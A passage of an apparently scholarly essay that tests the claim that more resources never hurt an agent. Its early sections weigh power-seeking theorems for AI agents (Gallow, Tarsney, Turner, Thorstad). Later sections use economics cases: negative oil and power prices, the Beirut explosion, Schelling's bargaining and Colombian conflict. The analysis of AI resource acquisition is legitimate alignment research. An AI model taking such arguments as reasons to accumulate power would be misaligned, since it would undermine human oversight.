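In Gallow's version, the agent chooses the option it would be most pleased to learn it had chosen. If it knows the prediction, it won't hand over a paperclip, because doing so would only leave it with one fewer. The predictor foresees this and gives it nothing. If the agent doesn't know the prediction, handing over a paperclip is good news, because it indicates that the agent has the 100 paperclips. The agent therefore gives up 90 paperclips to stay ignorant, hands over one more and ends up with 100 − 90 − 1 =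 9. An agent that could commit to a plan would refuse to give up the 90, hand over one paperclip later and end up with 99.

Gallow uses this case to explain different theories of planning, but it also shows where Good's theorem can fail. Tarsney gives chance events fixed probabilities, so learning something cannot change what the agent has already received. In Gallow's case, another party rewards the agent according to a prediction of its behavior, and knowing the prediction changes that behavior. The agent would do best to ignore the information, but it can't rely on doing so without a way to commit itself.

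Tarsney also applies Proposition 2 to money, energy and computing power, which might help an agent pursue any end. He calls this connection more tenuous, because it takes considerable idealisation to assume that such resources improve an agent's prospects for every end.

### When neither set contains the other

Tarsney concedes that inclusion and interiority will rarely, if ever, rank a real agent's options. Most choices close off some possibilities while leaving others open. He still thinks the results can be useful approximations, just as Good's theorem is informative even though information is almost never free.

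Turner and colleagues relax inclusion for their branches by requiring only that the larger set contain a relabelled copy of the smaller one. Tarsney proves that a random agent is then at least as likely to choose the larger set as the smaller, but the probabilities may be equal. Suppose one path leads to outcomes A, B and C with probabilities (1/2, 1/3, 1/6). A second path offers a choice between two lotteries over the same outcomes, (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). Swapping the labels A and B turns the first path's only lottery into the first of these two. An agent takes the first path if it prefers A to B and the second if it prefers B to A, so the extra lottery benefits only agents that would have taken the second path anyway.

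Proposition 5 is Tarsney's result that no measure of power favoured by most goals can rank every pair of positions. The example of the field also illustrates its proof. Suppose one resident has a veto, so she can rule out any one outcome and leave the other two with a 50% chance each. Another has the large budget and can raise the chance of any one outcome to 60%, leaving the others with 20% each.

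If a resident is easy to please and objects to only one outcome, the veto gives her a 100% chance of being satisfied, while the budget gives her 80%. If she is hard to please and wants only one outcome, the veto gives her 50% and the budget 60%. Most agents would therefore choose the veto in a population that is mostly easy to please, and the budget in one that is mostly hard to please. Neither population has to favor any of the three outcomes over the others, so to predict which position an agent would choose without knowing which outcome it prefers, one still has to know something about how many outcomes would satisfy it.

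This problem matters less if an agent has a good chance of absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No other position can be better for an agent that cares only about outcomes, and Tarsney shows that nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. He expects his results to predict much less if even the most powerful agents are far from absolute power, and if seeking power is risky or rules out things an agent may want, such as a quiet private life.

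### Random goals and the value of one's own choices

Gallow also studies agents with random goals. He assumes that each possible world has the same expected value for the agent, that values above and below that average are equally likely, and that the value of one world gives no information about the value of another. He proves that, in a one-off decision, such an agent is equally likely to prefer either of any two acts.

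This is consistent with Tarsney, because each of Gallow's one-off acts leads to a single lottery, while Tarsney compares sets from which an agent will choose later. Gallow also finds a bias in sequences of choices. Suppose an agent can take one prize today or wait and take one of four others on a later day. If the agent's values for the five prizes are drawn independently from the same distribution, today's prize has only a one-in-five chance of being the best. The agent will therefore usually wait, even though any particular later prize has only an even chance of being better than today's.

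Commenters on *Instrumental Convergence?*, a 2023 draft of Gallow's paper, made this point. One wrote that any two complete plans could be equally likely to beat each other even though almost all the best plans began with the same step, such as improving technology. The commenter imagined an agent with a million steps to adjust a thousand numbers that describe the world. The agent can change a number by 0.01 per step, or use one step to improve its technology and then change a number by 0.1 per step. The commenter expected that improving the technology would be better for most random goals.

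That seems right, but the improvement takes only one step in a million. If it took more than 900,000, the agent could make a greater total change without it. Gallow replied to the original proposal by pointing out two opposing biases. More plans begin with the powerful step, but those plans may leave more to chance, and he didn't know which bias would prevail. The commenter then removed the uncertainty from the proposal and kept the number of actions fixed, so that neither bias would apply.

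Gallow denies that a bias towards further choices is a bias towards power or survival. Suppose an agent can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if it survives. Only one plan takes the safe option immediately, while many begin with roulette. Under Gallow's assumptions, an agent that can stick to a plan is much more likely to begin with roulette, despite the one in six chance of dying.

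A deeper disagreement is about what counts as an outcome. Gallow thinks a description of the world should include what the agent chose to do. If so, neither set contains the other, for the same reason that dropping a gold bar doesn't undo having owned it. An agent that calculates digits of pi, for instance, might simply prefer not to interrupt its calculations.

Tarsney assigns utilities only to final outcomes, and different choices can lead to the same outcome. He acknowledges that an agent might have preferences about its own actions, including an aversion to seeking power, and that no goal would then be certain to attract every agent. But he argues that someone who knows nothing about an agent's preferences has no more reason to expect an aversion than an attraction, so agents might still choose power more often than not. This would preserve a tendency across most goals, but not the claim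 that having more is never worse for any goal.

### Assumptions about the agent

Thorstad agrees with Gallow that showing that artificial agents will seek power in a worrying sense requires substantial assumptions about them. He thinks these may need to cover how designers build a system, how well it learns and the environment it trains in. Money would be useful for many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare.

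He gives a similar reply to arguments that count rearrangements of an agent's goals. Suppose he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber, but that doesn't mean he could easily have become one. If blackmail and murder are added to the list, most rearrangements favour a crime, but he is no more likely to commit one.

Thorstad also shows that such counts depend on how one divides up the options. He replaces Turner and colleagues' single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states in which the agent does something harmless, such as counting sheep, and from which it can never return. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that agents will tend to enter it. Either this is an easy way to get agents to withdraw from the world, or a sensible agent would treat the sheep-counting states as much the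 same, in which case the number of states is a poor guide to what the agent will do.

Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, applies this kind of criticism to the model of Benson-Tilsen and Soares. He notes that the model takes the weight on each region as given, and that designers could put a high weight on the region where people live. The agent would then have reason to move resources into that region. This is a good objection to predictions of disaster, but it doesn't challenge monotonicity. An agent devoted to human welfare could also use more resources, and none of Thorstad's five general challenges to such theorems concerns the cost of storing or discarding resources.

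Even Turner, lead author of the best-known theorems, accepts that they need assumptions about the agent. In *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology* (2026), he uses "psychology" for anything that affects how a system computes its next action. He imagines standing in a hallway with a one-way door at each end, one leading to apples and the other to bananas. The building's layout prevents him from having both, but it doesn't determine which door he will choose. A commenter objected that the mix of available plans may still be informative, just as the number of ways to arrange gas particles explains why someone who closes a door between two containers won't trap 55% of the gas on one side.

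Other philosophers question how much follows from the usefulness of resources. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin argues that we first need an account of what it means to promote a goal, and that neither of two leading accounts implies that almost every agent has a reason to acquire extreme amounts of resources. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne point out that a state may seek power without destroying all its rivals, because it may also care somewhat about people elsewhere.

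### What would settle the disagreement

Gallow and Tarsney can agree that a larger set of lotteries does no harm if it costs nothing and the agent cares only about final outcomes. They disagree about how much we can learn from this about real agents. That depends partly on what those agents want, including whether they care how they reach an outcome. For AI systems, finding out requires evidence about the goals that training produces, as one commenter on Gallow's draft suggested.

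The rest depends on the costs of storing or discarding the resource, of other people's reactions, of considering the extra options and of choosing badly among them. These costs vary from one resource to another.

The size of these costs also matters. An agent can bear a small cost and still be better off if the resource improves its prospects. But if the resource is merely harmless, like a candle to someone who never lights one, any cost of keeping it makes the owner worse off unless they can get rid of it for free.

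## Can unwanted resources be discarded or kept for nothing?

An agent with no use for a resource can get rid of it or leave it idle. The inclusion proof works only if at least one of these is free. Economists have focused mostly on the cost of disposal, because it determines whether a price can fall below zero.

### Free disposal in equilibrium theory

General equilibrium theory is the study of whether one set of prices can balance supply and demand in every market at once. Arrow and Debreu (1954), in *Existence of an Equilibrium for a Competitive Economy*, proved that it can under fairly general conditions. In their model, each firm chooses its most profitable production plan at the going prices, and each consumer chooses the bundle she likes best among those she can afford. Prices may be zero but not negative. If z is demand minus supply for a good and p is its price, equilibrium requires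 z ≤ 0 and p × z = 0. So either supply equals demand, or some of the good is left over and its price is zero.

Nobody in this model has to store the surplus or take it away. Debreu made this assumption explicit in his book *Theory of Value* (1959), as a claim about what firms can do. A production plan lists outputs as positive numbers and inputs as negative ones, so the plan (−1, 0) uses up one unit of the first good and produces nothing. Free disposal means that every plan that uses up goods and produces nothing is possible. In an example from Border's lecture notes (2017), firms can only destroy goods.

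Free disposal rules out negative prices. Suppose salty waste water has a price of −$5 a barrel. A firm that can destroy it for nothing makes $5 on every barrel it accepts, so it wants an unlimited number of barrels. Demand exceeds supply at any price below zero, so no negative price can be an equilibrium.

Bergstrom points out that a consumer, like the firm, can absorb an unwanted good. If any amount of the good is harmless to her and she still wants other things, she will accept any amount at a negative price and spend the proceeds. A good therefore cannot have a negative price in competitive equilibrium if there is at least one such consumer, or at least one firm that can dispose of any amount of it without using other inputs or producing anything harmful.

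Yang also shows that, for indivisible objects, letting a single agent discard things always has the same effect on whether an equilibrium exists as letting everyone do so. For example, he takes the agent whose values for a, b and c appeared in the earlier table and adds a buyer who values a or b alone at 5, the two together at 7 and every other bundle at 0. No prices will allocate all three objects if both must keep whatever they get. But if the new buyer can discard things, prices of 4 for a, 4 for b and 0 for c work, because the original agent can buy a while the new buyer buys b, takes c for free and discards it.

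Economists later proved that an equilibrium can exist without assuming free disposal. Hart and Kuhn gave one proof in *A Proof of the Existence of Equilibrium without the Free Disposal Assumption* (1975). Bergstrom's *How to Discard Free Disposability* (1976) gave another, which also drops the assumption that people prefer more to less and adds no new assumptions. Without free disposal, however, some equilibrium prices may have to be negative.

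These proofs cover economies with finitely many agents. *Walrasian equilibrium theory with and without free-disposal* (Anderson, Duanmu and colleagues, 2021) describes an infinite economy where they fail. It has one good that everyone likes and one that everyone dislikes, but agent 10 dislikes the bad one only a tenth as much as agent 1 does, agent 100 a hundredth as much, and so on. If the price of the disliked good is zero or higher, nobody takes any. If the price is even slightly negative, infinitely many agents dislike the good so little that they want as much as they can hold. Demand jumps from zero to infinity, so no price balances the market. *On a Problem of Proving the Existence of an Equilibrium* (Yamazaki) shows that large economies can still have an equilibrium without free disposal if prices can be negative and people's tastes meet a mild condition.

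Free disposal is therefore a convenient assumption in most of this theory, and the theory's success is not evidence that real owners can discard things for nothing.

### What a useless unit costs its owner

Suppose an agent has one unit of something it will never use. It can discard the unit once, at a cost of d, or keep it for T periods at an upkeep of h per period. It will choose the cheaper option, so its loss is

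min(d, hT).

Suppose d = 5 and h = 1. If T = 3, the agent does best to keep the unit, and loses 3. If T = 10, the agent would lose 10 by keeping the unit, so it discards the unit immediately and loses 5. An agent that keeps the unit for a while and then discards it loses more than one that discards it at the start.

An agent that doesn't know T can't be sure of choosing correctly. It could keep the unit until it has spent 5 on upkeep and then discard it. If the need to hold the unit ends within five periods, the agent pays no more than it would have if it had known T. Otherwise it pays 10 instead of 5, so it never pays more than twice the minimum.

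For any positive T, the loss is zero only if disposal or upkeep is free. Debreu sets d to zero. Benson-Tilsen and Soares set h to zero by giving their agent a free warehouse, so their proofs hold no matter how hard it is to destroy things. The formula also covers sales. If a buyer pays 2, d is −2 and the loss becomes a gain.

Arguably, few resources are certain to be useless. Bostrom's agent, for example, always has a use for more computers to check its paperclips. But a possible future use justifies only a limited amount of upkeep. Suppose the unit above has a 10% chance of being worth 40 at the end, so its expected value is 4. Keeping it for three periods then brings an expected gain of 1. Keeping it for ten periods brings an expected loss of 6, so the agent does better to discard it and lose 5.

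d and h are fixed in the formula, but in practice both can rise suddenly when many owners have the same surplus at once.

### Crude oil below zero

This happened in the US oil market in April 2020. A futures contract is an agreement to buy or sell something at a later date. The main US crude oil contract covers 1,000 barrels of West Texas Intermediate, for delivery at Cushing, Oklahoma. Most traders who buy a contract sell it before it expires. Only about 1% of these contracts end in delivery, according to the US Energy Information Administration's *Low liquidity and limited available storage pushed WTI crude oil futures prices* (2020).

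On 20 April, the day before the May contract expired, its price fell from $17.73 a barrel to a settlement price of −$37.63. The lowest trade was at −$40.32. These figures come from the *Interim Staff Report* (2020) of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates the market. At the settlement price, a trader had to pay $37,630 to get out of one contract.

Traders could not simply abandon the contract, because anyone who still held it at expiry had to take the oil at Cushing. The pandemic had cut demand, so US refineries were processing 24% less oil than a year earlier and the surplus was going into storage. The tanks at Cushing were only 76% full, but other customers may already have leased much of the remaining space. EIA thought that traders with no prior arrangement would probably have to pay much higher rates for the rest. Traders also struggled to find anyone willing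 to take over their contracts, so it had become expensive both to store the oil and to get rid of it.

Oil was still valuable to people who could store it. The June contract settled at about $20.43 that day, $58.06 higher than the May contract. Someone with an empty tank at Cushing could therefore be paid to take oil in May and agree to sell it for June delivery. Arrow and Debreu treat the same good at two dates or in two places as two different commodities. By that standard, May oil at Cushing was a bad for a few hours, even though June oil was still a good.

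It is unclear how much of the fall was due to storage. CFTC staff also describe thin trading and an unusually large number of open contracts, and they don't identify a root cause. Berkovitz (2020), in *Statement of Commissioner Dan M. Berkovitz Regarding the CFTC Staff Report*, called their work incomplete and inadequate for that reason, and noted that the futures price had diverged from prices in physical markets. EIA expected few sellers of physical oil to pay buyers to take it, and the May contract recovered to $10.01 the next day, so the episode doesn't show that oil in general had become a burden. But it does show that owners of a valuable commodity can briefly be unable to dispose of it for free, and one such case is enough to refute the claim that more is *never* worse.

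Some financial software relied on prices staying above zero. Common formulas for pricing options use the logarithm of the asset's price, which is undefined for negative numbers. On 8 April, the company that runs the exchange told its members that it would give one day's notice before switching to a formula that could handle negative prices.

### Electricity that nobody wants

Negative prices are much more common in electricity markets. The German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur (2026), counted 573 hours with negative wholesale prices in 2025, or 6.5% of the year, up from 457 in 2024. In the first half of 2026, Germany had 299 such hours, France had 413 and Spain had more than 600, according to the *European Price Sensitive Curtailment Report* (2026) by the analysts Montel EnAppSys.

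Electricity can be a burden at noon and scarce in the evening. On 1 May 2026, a public holiday with clear skies over most of Europe, the German price fell to about −€500 per megawatt-hour, the lowest that the auction allows. On 24 June, during a heatwave, it reached €747.10 just before 9 pm, according to SMARD's *Slight increase in generation and consumption* (2026). An owner with a large enough battery could store the noon surplus until evening, but without one the power has to be used or disposed of immediately.

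Open Energy Tracker gives several reasons why producers keep running when prices are negative. Some plants are inflexible, some receive subsidies for producing even at negative prices, and some have no technical means of switching off. An inflexible plant can either shut down and restart, at a cost of d, or keep running and lose hT. Suppose it loses €2,000 for every hour it runs at a negative price, and shutting down and restarting would cost €15,000. If prices stay negative for three hours, the operator does best to keep running and lose €6,000, but over ten hours running would lose €20,000, so it does better to shut down.

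A subsidized producer may not lose money when the market price is negative. A wind farm that receives a subsidy of €60 per megawatt-hour still earns €40 when the price is −€20. Its owner still wants the electricity, because somebody else pays for the disposal. Counting the hours with negative prices therefore overstates how often producers wish they had produced less.

The response to new rules in Germany suggests that disposal can become cheaper. Since February 2025, new plants there have lost their support as soon as the price turns negative, so many now stop producing at that point. In the first half of 2026, German producers withheld 1,463 gigawatt-hours of renewable power because of negative prices, 20% more than in the first half of 2025, while the number of hours with negative prices fell from 389 to 299. In France, where many plants have contracts that make it worthwhile to keep producing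 at prices just below zero, the amount withheld fell by 32% over the same period, while the number of negative hours rose from 363 to 413.

Weather and nuclear output also differed between the two years, so the rules may explain only part of the change. Equipment matters too. Amprion's *Market Report 2026* (2026), from a German grid operator, reports that new ways of turning down solar panels when prices are negative relieved the problem in 2025. A remote switch brings a solar farm close to having free disposal, which it may otherwise lack entirely.

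### Body fat in small birds

Animals store energy as fat, and small birds rely on it to survive winter nights and days without food. Yet birds often keep their reserves below the maximum, which *Evidence of the Trade-Off between Starvation and Predation Risks in Ducks* describes as surprising if fat only protects them. The usual explanation is that a heavier bird uses more energy to fly and is slower to escape from a predator. Birds are also exposed to predators while feeding to build up fat, but that danger comes from acquiring fat rather than carrying it.

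The best amount of fat for a bird to carry depends on the number of predators. As an invented example, suppose a bird with no fat has a 20% chance of starving over the winter, and each gram of fat halves that chance. Each gram also raises the bird's chance of being caught by one percentage point if hawks are rare, or two if they are common. The table gives the sum of the two risks.

| Fat carried | Risk of death, hawks rare | Risk of death, hawks common |
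|---|---|---|
| 0 g | 20% | 20% |
| 1 g | 11% | 12% |
| 2 g | 7% | 9% |
| 3 g | 5.5% | 8.5% |
| 4 g | 5.25% | 9.25% |
| 5 g | 5.6% | 10.6% |

The bird does best with four grams when hawks are rare and three when they are common. Each gram beyond that makes it worse off, even if the food is free.

Observations of wild birds fit this pattern. According to *Winter body mass and over-ocean flocking as components of danger management*, a study of Pacific dunlins, a wading bird, researchers have found that shorebirds and forest birds carry less fat in midwinter than they did decades ago. They link the change to the recovery of birds of prey after the pesticide DDT was banned in the 1970s. *Beyond Circannual Fattening* reports that snowfinches, which live high in the mountains where predators are thought to be fewer, carry the most fat in midwinter.

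This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive. The snowfinch researchers did not measure predation, and milder winters could also have reduced how much fat other birds need. It is more certain that carrying fat physically burdens birds than that this burden explains these particular changes.

### Refusing, selling and abandoning

A defender of monotonicity could reply that a capable agent would avoid such losses by refusing, selling or abandoning what it doesn't want.

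An agent can avoid an unwanted resource if it can refuse it for free before it arrives. An agent with a free choice between r and r′ does at least as well as one that holds r, however high the upkeep on r′. But this shows only that *offers* of more resources never hurt. An agent that already holds r′ may be unable to return to r for free. The oil traders could have declined to buy their contracts weeks earlier, when the price was positive, but by 20 April they already held them.

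Refusal also works badly when useful and useless things arrive together, as with Alice's eggs. In the Permian Basin of Texas, much of the natural gas comes up with oil, so a company that wants the oil can't refuse the gas. In March 2019, gas prices at the Waha hub there fell below zero because pipelines couldn't carry the extra supply. The company should still take both if the oil is worth more than the cost of dealing with the gas. With d = 5, h = 1 and ten periods, oil worth 8 leaves a gain of 3. That is better than nothing, but the gas has left the company worse off than it would be with the oil alone.

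Selling is easiest when many people want the resource and it costs little to move. An agent that keeps its wealth as money in a bank avoids most of the trouble of owning oil or horses. Selling can fail when the event that made the resource useless to its owner also made it useless to likely buyers. Selling also becomes harder as an agent's share of the total grows, because its sales push down the price and fewer outsiders have room for more.

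If no one wants the resource, the owner may have to pay someone to take it. In one of Yang's examples, most agents would lose at least 6 by accepting a certain object. One agent wants two other objects and would lose only 1 by taking the unwanted object as well. In equilibrium, the unwanted object has a price of −5, so its original owner loses 5 by paying this agent, who minds it least, to take it.

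An owner can abandon a gold bar by leaving it by the road. Abandonment fails when the resource comes with an obligation that stays with the owner, as when a partner who leaves an indebted firm remains liable for its debts. An agent beyond the reach of any court could ignore a debt or a delivery contract, so a sufficiently powerful agent might escape many of these costs. It could not escape physical costs by ignoring them, because unwanted oil still takes up space and a power plant with no off switch still produces power.

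Some disposal looks free only because the harm falls on other people. A factory can release carbon dioxide into the air without paying anything, but this isn't free disposal in the strict sense, because it has a harmful by-product. Anderson and colleagues write that an equilibrium with a zero price for such emissions is "a recipe for accelerating climate change", and that slowing it requires a negative price, so that emitters pay. Releasing the gas is free for an agent that cares nothing about the climate, but an agent that wants a stable climate is worse off with every tonne, even if it pays nothing.

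## Does holding resources have side effects?

Even a resource that costs nothing to store can harm its owner. The harm may be physical, as when a barrel leaks or a haystack catches fire. If there are other agents, it may also be strategic, because they may notice what the owner has and change how they behave.

### The ammonium nitrate in Beirut

In November 2013, a ship arrived in Beirut carrying ammonium nitrate, a common fertiliser that can explode. In October 2014, about 2,750 tonnes of it went into hangar 12 at the port, where it stayed until it exploded during a fire on 4 August 2020. According to Human Rights Watch's *They Killed Us from the Inside* (2021), the explosion killed 218 people, wounded 7,000 and damaged 77,000 apartments. The World Bank estimated the material damage at $3.8 billion to $4.6 billion.

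Nobody was using the stock, and the army said it had no need for it. Customs officials repeatedly tried to sell or re-export it, but they kept using the wrong legal procedure even after judges pointed out the mistake. Legal experts say customs could have auctioned the cargo or disposed of it without a court order.

So the stock was cheap to keep and may have been cheap to get rid of. Storage was cheap partly because officials kept the stock in a poorly secured and ventilated hangar alongside other flammable or explosive materials. Guards and a safer building would have cost money but reduced the risk. Owners can often choose between paying for upkeep and bearing a side effect, so a low storage bill is no evidence that a resource is harmless. If there is a chance q each year of an accident that costs L, the risk adds an average of qL a year to the cost of keeping the stock. A one-in-a-thousand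 chance of a $4 billion accident adds $4 million a year, although in most years the owner would see none of that cost.

An agent that knew this, and could discard the stock for less, would discard it. Free disposal therefore protects an agent from physical side effects if it recognises the danger in time and can act. In Beirut, many senior officials had been warned. But Human Rights Watch also reports that the port authority's seven seats were divided among the main political factions, and that power struggles paralysed its decisions.

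Most of the harm fell on people who had no say over the cargo. An agent that didn't care about them would count only its own losses, but it would still have to keep anything it valued away from the hangar. Some resources, such as fuel, explosives and charged batteries, are both useful and dangerous because they can release a lot of energy quickly. Money in a bank carries no comparable physical risk.

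### When losing an option helps

Money can still be a disadvantage when other people know about it. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) that wealth, physical strength and military power are not always advantages in a negotiation, where "weakness is often strength, freedom may be freedom to capitulate". A negotiator who is able to give way may have to if the other side visibly can't.

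The game of Chicken is a simple example. Two drivers race towards each other on a narrow road, and each can swerve or go straight. The first number in each cell is the outcome's value to the first driver, and the second is its value to the second driver.

| | Second driver swerves | Second driver goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| First driver swerves | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| First driver goes straight | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

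Each driver wants to do the opposite of what the other does. The game therefore has two equilibria in which one driver gives way, but nothing in the game determines which one. In a third, the mixed equilibrium, both choose at random. If the second driver swerves with probability p, the first gets 3p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 2p on average by swerving and 4p by going straight. These are equal when p is ½, so in the mixed equilibrium each driver gets 2 on average and they crash a quarter of the time.

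Now suppose the first driver pulls off her steering wheel and throws it out of the window, where the second driver can see it. He can now get 1 by swerving or 0 by going straight, so he swerves and she gets 4. In Schelling's own version, a driver speeds up until he cannot stop, and once the other driver realises this, he has to yield.

In a game of chicken, a driver with a steering wheel can go straight or swerve, while a driver without one can only go straight. The wheel gives her more actions but removes an outcome. Without it, the other driver swerves when she goes straight, but with it, going straight has an even chance of ending in a crash. The inclusion proof assumes that an action leads to the same outcome whatever else the agent could have done. That assumption fails when other agents respond to her options as well as her choice.

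The driver gains only if her rival sees that the wheel is gone and acts on it. Suppose he notices with probability q and otherwise keeps choosing at random. She gets 4q + 2(1 − q) = 2 + 2q on average, so she gains nothing if he never notices. If he isn't watching and was sure that she would give way, he goes straight, and she gets 0 instead of the 1 she could have got by swerving. Both drivers also get 0 if they throw out their wheels at the same moment.

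In an example from Schelling, a buyer would pay up to $20,000 for a house, and the seller knows it. The buyer then makes a binding bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000, and he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more. At a price of $16,000 he still gains $4,000. At $17,000 he would gain $3,000 on the house and lose $5,000 on the bet, so he would walk away. If the seller can see the bet and its terms, she does best to accept $16,000. The bet makes every price above $16,000 worse for the buyer and no price better, yet he ends up paying less for the house.

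Outside markets, Schelling suggests that a government unable to collect taxes or control its balance of payments may receive aid that others would withhold if it could manage its own resources. In *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2005* (2005), which announced his share of the Nobel prize, the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences credited him with showing that a party can gain by "overtly worsening its own options".

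More resources can also help someone win such contests. In a footnote, Schelling imagines that the right of way might go to the first driver who has visibly bought insurance against everything, since that driver no longer has a reason to avoid an accident. In a standoff like this, a resource tends to hurt its owner if it makes giving way easier and to help if it makes standing firm easier, even if the owner never uses it.

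### Destroying part of an endowment

A trader can also gain by having less to sell. An example that goes back to *A note on Gale's example* (Aumann and Peleg, 1974) has two goods, apples and loaves, and two people with the same tastes. One starts with 20 apples and the other with 10 loaves. Both want a balance of the two goods. Someone with two apples for every loaf would give up eight apples for one more loaf, while someone with equal amounts would swap them one for one.

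They trade at the price that balances supply and demand. The table compares what happens if the apple owner brings all her apples to market with what happens if she first destroys half of them.

| | She brings 20 apples | She brings 10 apples |
|---|---|---|
| Price of an apple | ⅛ of a loaf | 1 loaf |
| Total value of her apples | 2½ loaves | 10 loaves |
| What she ends up with | 4 apples and 2 loaves | 5 apples and 5 loaves |
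| What the loaf owner ends up with | 16 apples and 8 loaves | 5 apples and 5 loaves |

Destroying ten apples leaves her with both more apples and more loaves, and leaves the loaf owner with fewer of each. Her remaining apples are each worth eight times as much, which more than makes up for having half as many.

She would do even better to hide the ten apples and eat them afterwards, ending up with 15 apples and 5 loaves. Andrew Postlewaite proved in 1979 that if a rule for exchanging goods never leaves anyone worse off than not trading, and never misses a trade that would benefit everyone, there will be situations in which someone gains by tampering with what they bring to market, for instance by withholding some of it.

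The example works only if the owner holds enough to move the price. If there were a thousand apple owners and a thousand loaf owners, one person who destroyed ten apples would barely affect the price and would lose half her wealth. An ordinary household therefore has little to fear from this effect. An agent that owns most of the world's supply of something has more reason to worry, although it also has more ways to control how much it sells.

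### Information that removes insurance

Information is a resource too, and by Good's theorem, free information can't harm an expected utility maximiser. But the theorem assumes that the agent's other prospects stay fixed. Hirshleifer (1971) showed in *The Private and Social Value of Information* that a whole community may be willing to pay an outsider not to reveal something, because the news would destroy its members' chance to insure one another.

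Suppose Ana's farm will produce 100 sacks of grain if the season is wet and nothing if it is dry. Ben's farm will do the reverse, and the two seasons are equally likely. Both farmers dislike risk, and each one's utility is the square root of the number of sacks they end up with. If they agree in advance to share equally, each gets 50 sacks for certain, for a utility of about 7.1. If someone announces the season before they can agree, the farmer with the good harvest has no reason to share. Before the announcement, each farmer therefore faces an even chance of 100 sacks or none, which has an expected utility of 5. Each would give up to 25 of their 50 sacks to prevent the announcement.

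The announcement does no harm if the farmers make a binding agreement first. Information can also help them produce more. Suppose the farmer whose crop would fail can plant something else after hearing the announcement. If the new crop yields more than about 17 sacks, both farmers are better off with the announcement, even without insurance. Hirshleifer likewise notes that better production decisions have to be weighed against the extra risk.

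A person who learns something *privately* can gain a lot from it. In Hirshleifer's main example, everyone has a claim to 200 units of corn if next year is good and 80 if it is bad. Someone who alone knows that the year will be good can sell the worthless bad-year claim at the going price and buy 133 more units of good-year corn, for a total of 333. If everyone knows, prices change at once and everyone gets the same 200 units they would have had without the information.

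But having private information can be harmful if others know that one has it. Suppose Ana receives an accurate forecast and Ben doesn't.

| | Ana's expected utility |
|---|---|
| Nobody has the forecast | 7.1 |
| Ana has it and Ben doesn't suspect | 8.5 |
| Ana has it and Ben knows she does | 5 |
| Everyone has it | 5 |

If Ben suspects nothing, Ana shares when the forecast is dry and refuses when it is wet. If he knows about the forecast, he realises she would offer to share only when her own crop was going to fail, so he refuses. She would gladly promise to ignore the forecast, but he can't check whether she has. The same can happen with health insurance, and fear of losing cover is one reason people turn down free genetic tests.

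*The Two Faces of Information* presents a later economic model in which public information helps people protect themselves from shocks but makes it harder for them to share the risk through trade. When sharing the risk is the better form of protection, accurate public information can make society worse off even if it is free.

### Oil and coffee in Colombia

The examples so far show that side effects are possible, but not which way they usually go. Dube and Vargas Duque (2013), in *Commodity price shocks and civil conflict*, found effects in both directions within one country. They studied the civil war in Colombia, where coffee and oil were the two largest exports, and used changes in world prices as a natural experiment. When the price of a commodity moved, they checked whether violence changed more in the municipalities that produced more of it. Simply comparing rich municipalities with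 poor ones would not have shown whether wealth affected violence or violence affected wealth.

When coffee prices fell, violence rose more in municipalities that grew more coffee, and when oil prices rose, it rose more in the oil region. A prepublication draft estimates that the 68% fall in coffee prices between 1997 and 2003 led to 4% more guerrilla attacks, 7% more paramilitary attacks and 6% more casualties in the average coffee municipality than in areas without coffee. It also estimates that the 137% rise in oil prices between 1998 and 2005 increased paramilitary attacks by an additional 13% in oil-producing areas.

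Their explanation begins with the choice between working and fighting. Growing coffee takes a lot of labour, so a higher coffee price raises wages and makes it more expensive for armed groups to recruit. Producing oil takes much less labour, so a higher oil price does little for the wages of potential recruits, but it brings local governments more money, which armed groups can try to seize.

Suppose a labourer can earn 10 a day picking coffee or 9 by joining an armed group, so he picks coffee. If the price of coffee falls, his wage might drop to 6 while the group, which has other sources of income, can still pay him 8, so he joins. He might also join if the price of oil rises, because the group might then be able to pay him 12 while his wage stays at 10. Whether a price rise makes joining more or less attractive depends on whether it raises earnings more from theft or from honest work.

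Dube and Vargas Duque support this explanation with evidence that wages fell in coffee areas and municipal revenue rose in oil areas. They found the same pattern in six other industries. According to a summary by Conexión INTAL (2015), an Inter-American Development Bank publication, sugar, bananas, palm and tobacco behaved like coffee, while coal and gold behaved like oil.

This is good evidence that the type of resource matters, but it doesn't show that oil left its owners worse off overall, because the study measured violence and the oil areas also gained revenue. The study compared municipalities with each other, so it can't be used to estimate how much price changes affected violence in Colombia as a whole. The price changes also made existing resources more valuable without giving anyone more of them. Studies that compare entire countries have reached conflicting conclusions about whether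 commodity prices cause civil wars, partly because the studies measure price shocks differently.

The Colombian results suggest that an agent deciding whether to acquire something should consider who else could take it and what they would give up by trying. A resource can make its owner safer if its benefits spread to potential attackers, as coffee income does through wages, and less safe if it is easy to seize and gives outsiders little reason to keep the peace. Weapons can increase an attacker's losses, but they can also give rivals a reason to arm themselves. As Gallow notes, people may also resent wealth they have no hope of taking.

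### Hiding the holdings

An agent that hides a resource may avoid these reactions. Hiding works well for the apple owner, and for Ana if Ben doesn't suspect that she has a forecast. Hiding gold could also keep thieves from coming to look for it.

In Chicken, however, the driver benefits because her rival *believes* she can't swerve. If she throws out one steering wheel and keeps a spare under the seat, she has to convince him that there is no spare. Schelling points out that it is easier to prove something true than something false. A buyer who really is poor can show the seller audited accounts, while a rich buyer who wants to seem poor has no such evidence. So having less can still be better than having more and hiding it.

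Larger holdings are also harder to hide. A person can hide a gold bar, but not an oil field or a thousand power plants. Using a hidden resource may reveal it, and guarding the secret adds to its upkeep. Even without proof, if the loaf owner suspects that more apples are coming, he may wait for the price to fall. Once hiding is common, people with nothing to hide may struggle to convince others of that. Secrecy also doesn't prevent physical side effects. A hidden stock of explosives can still catch fire, and firefighters may not know it is there.

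### Giving up the option but keeping the resource

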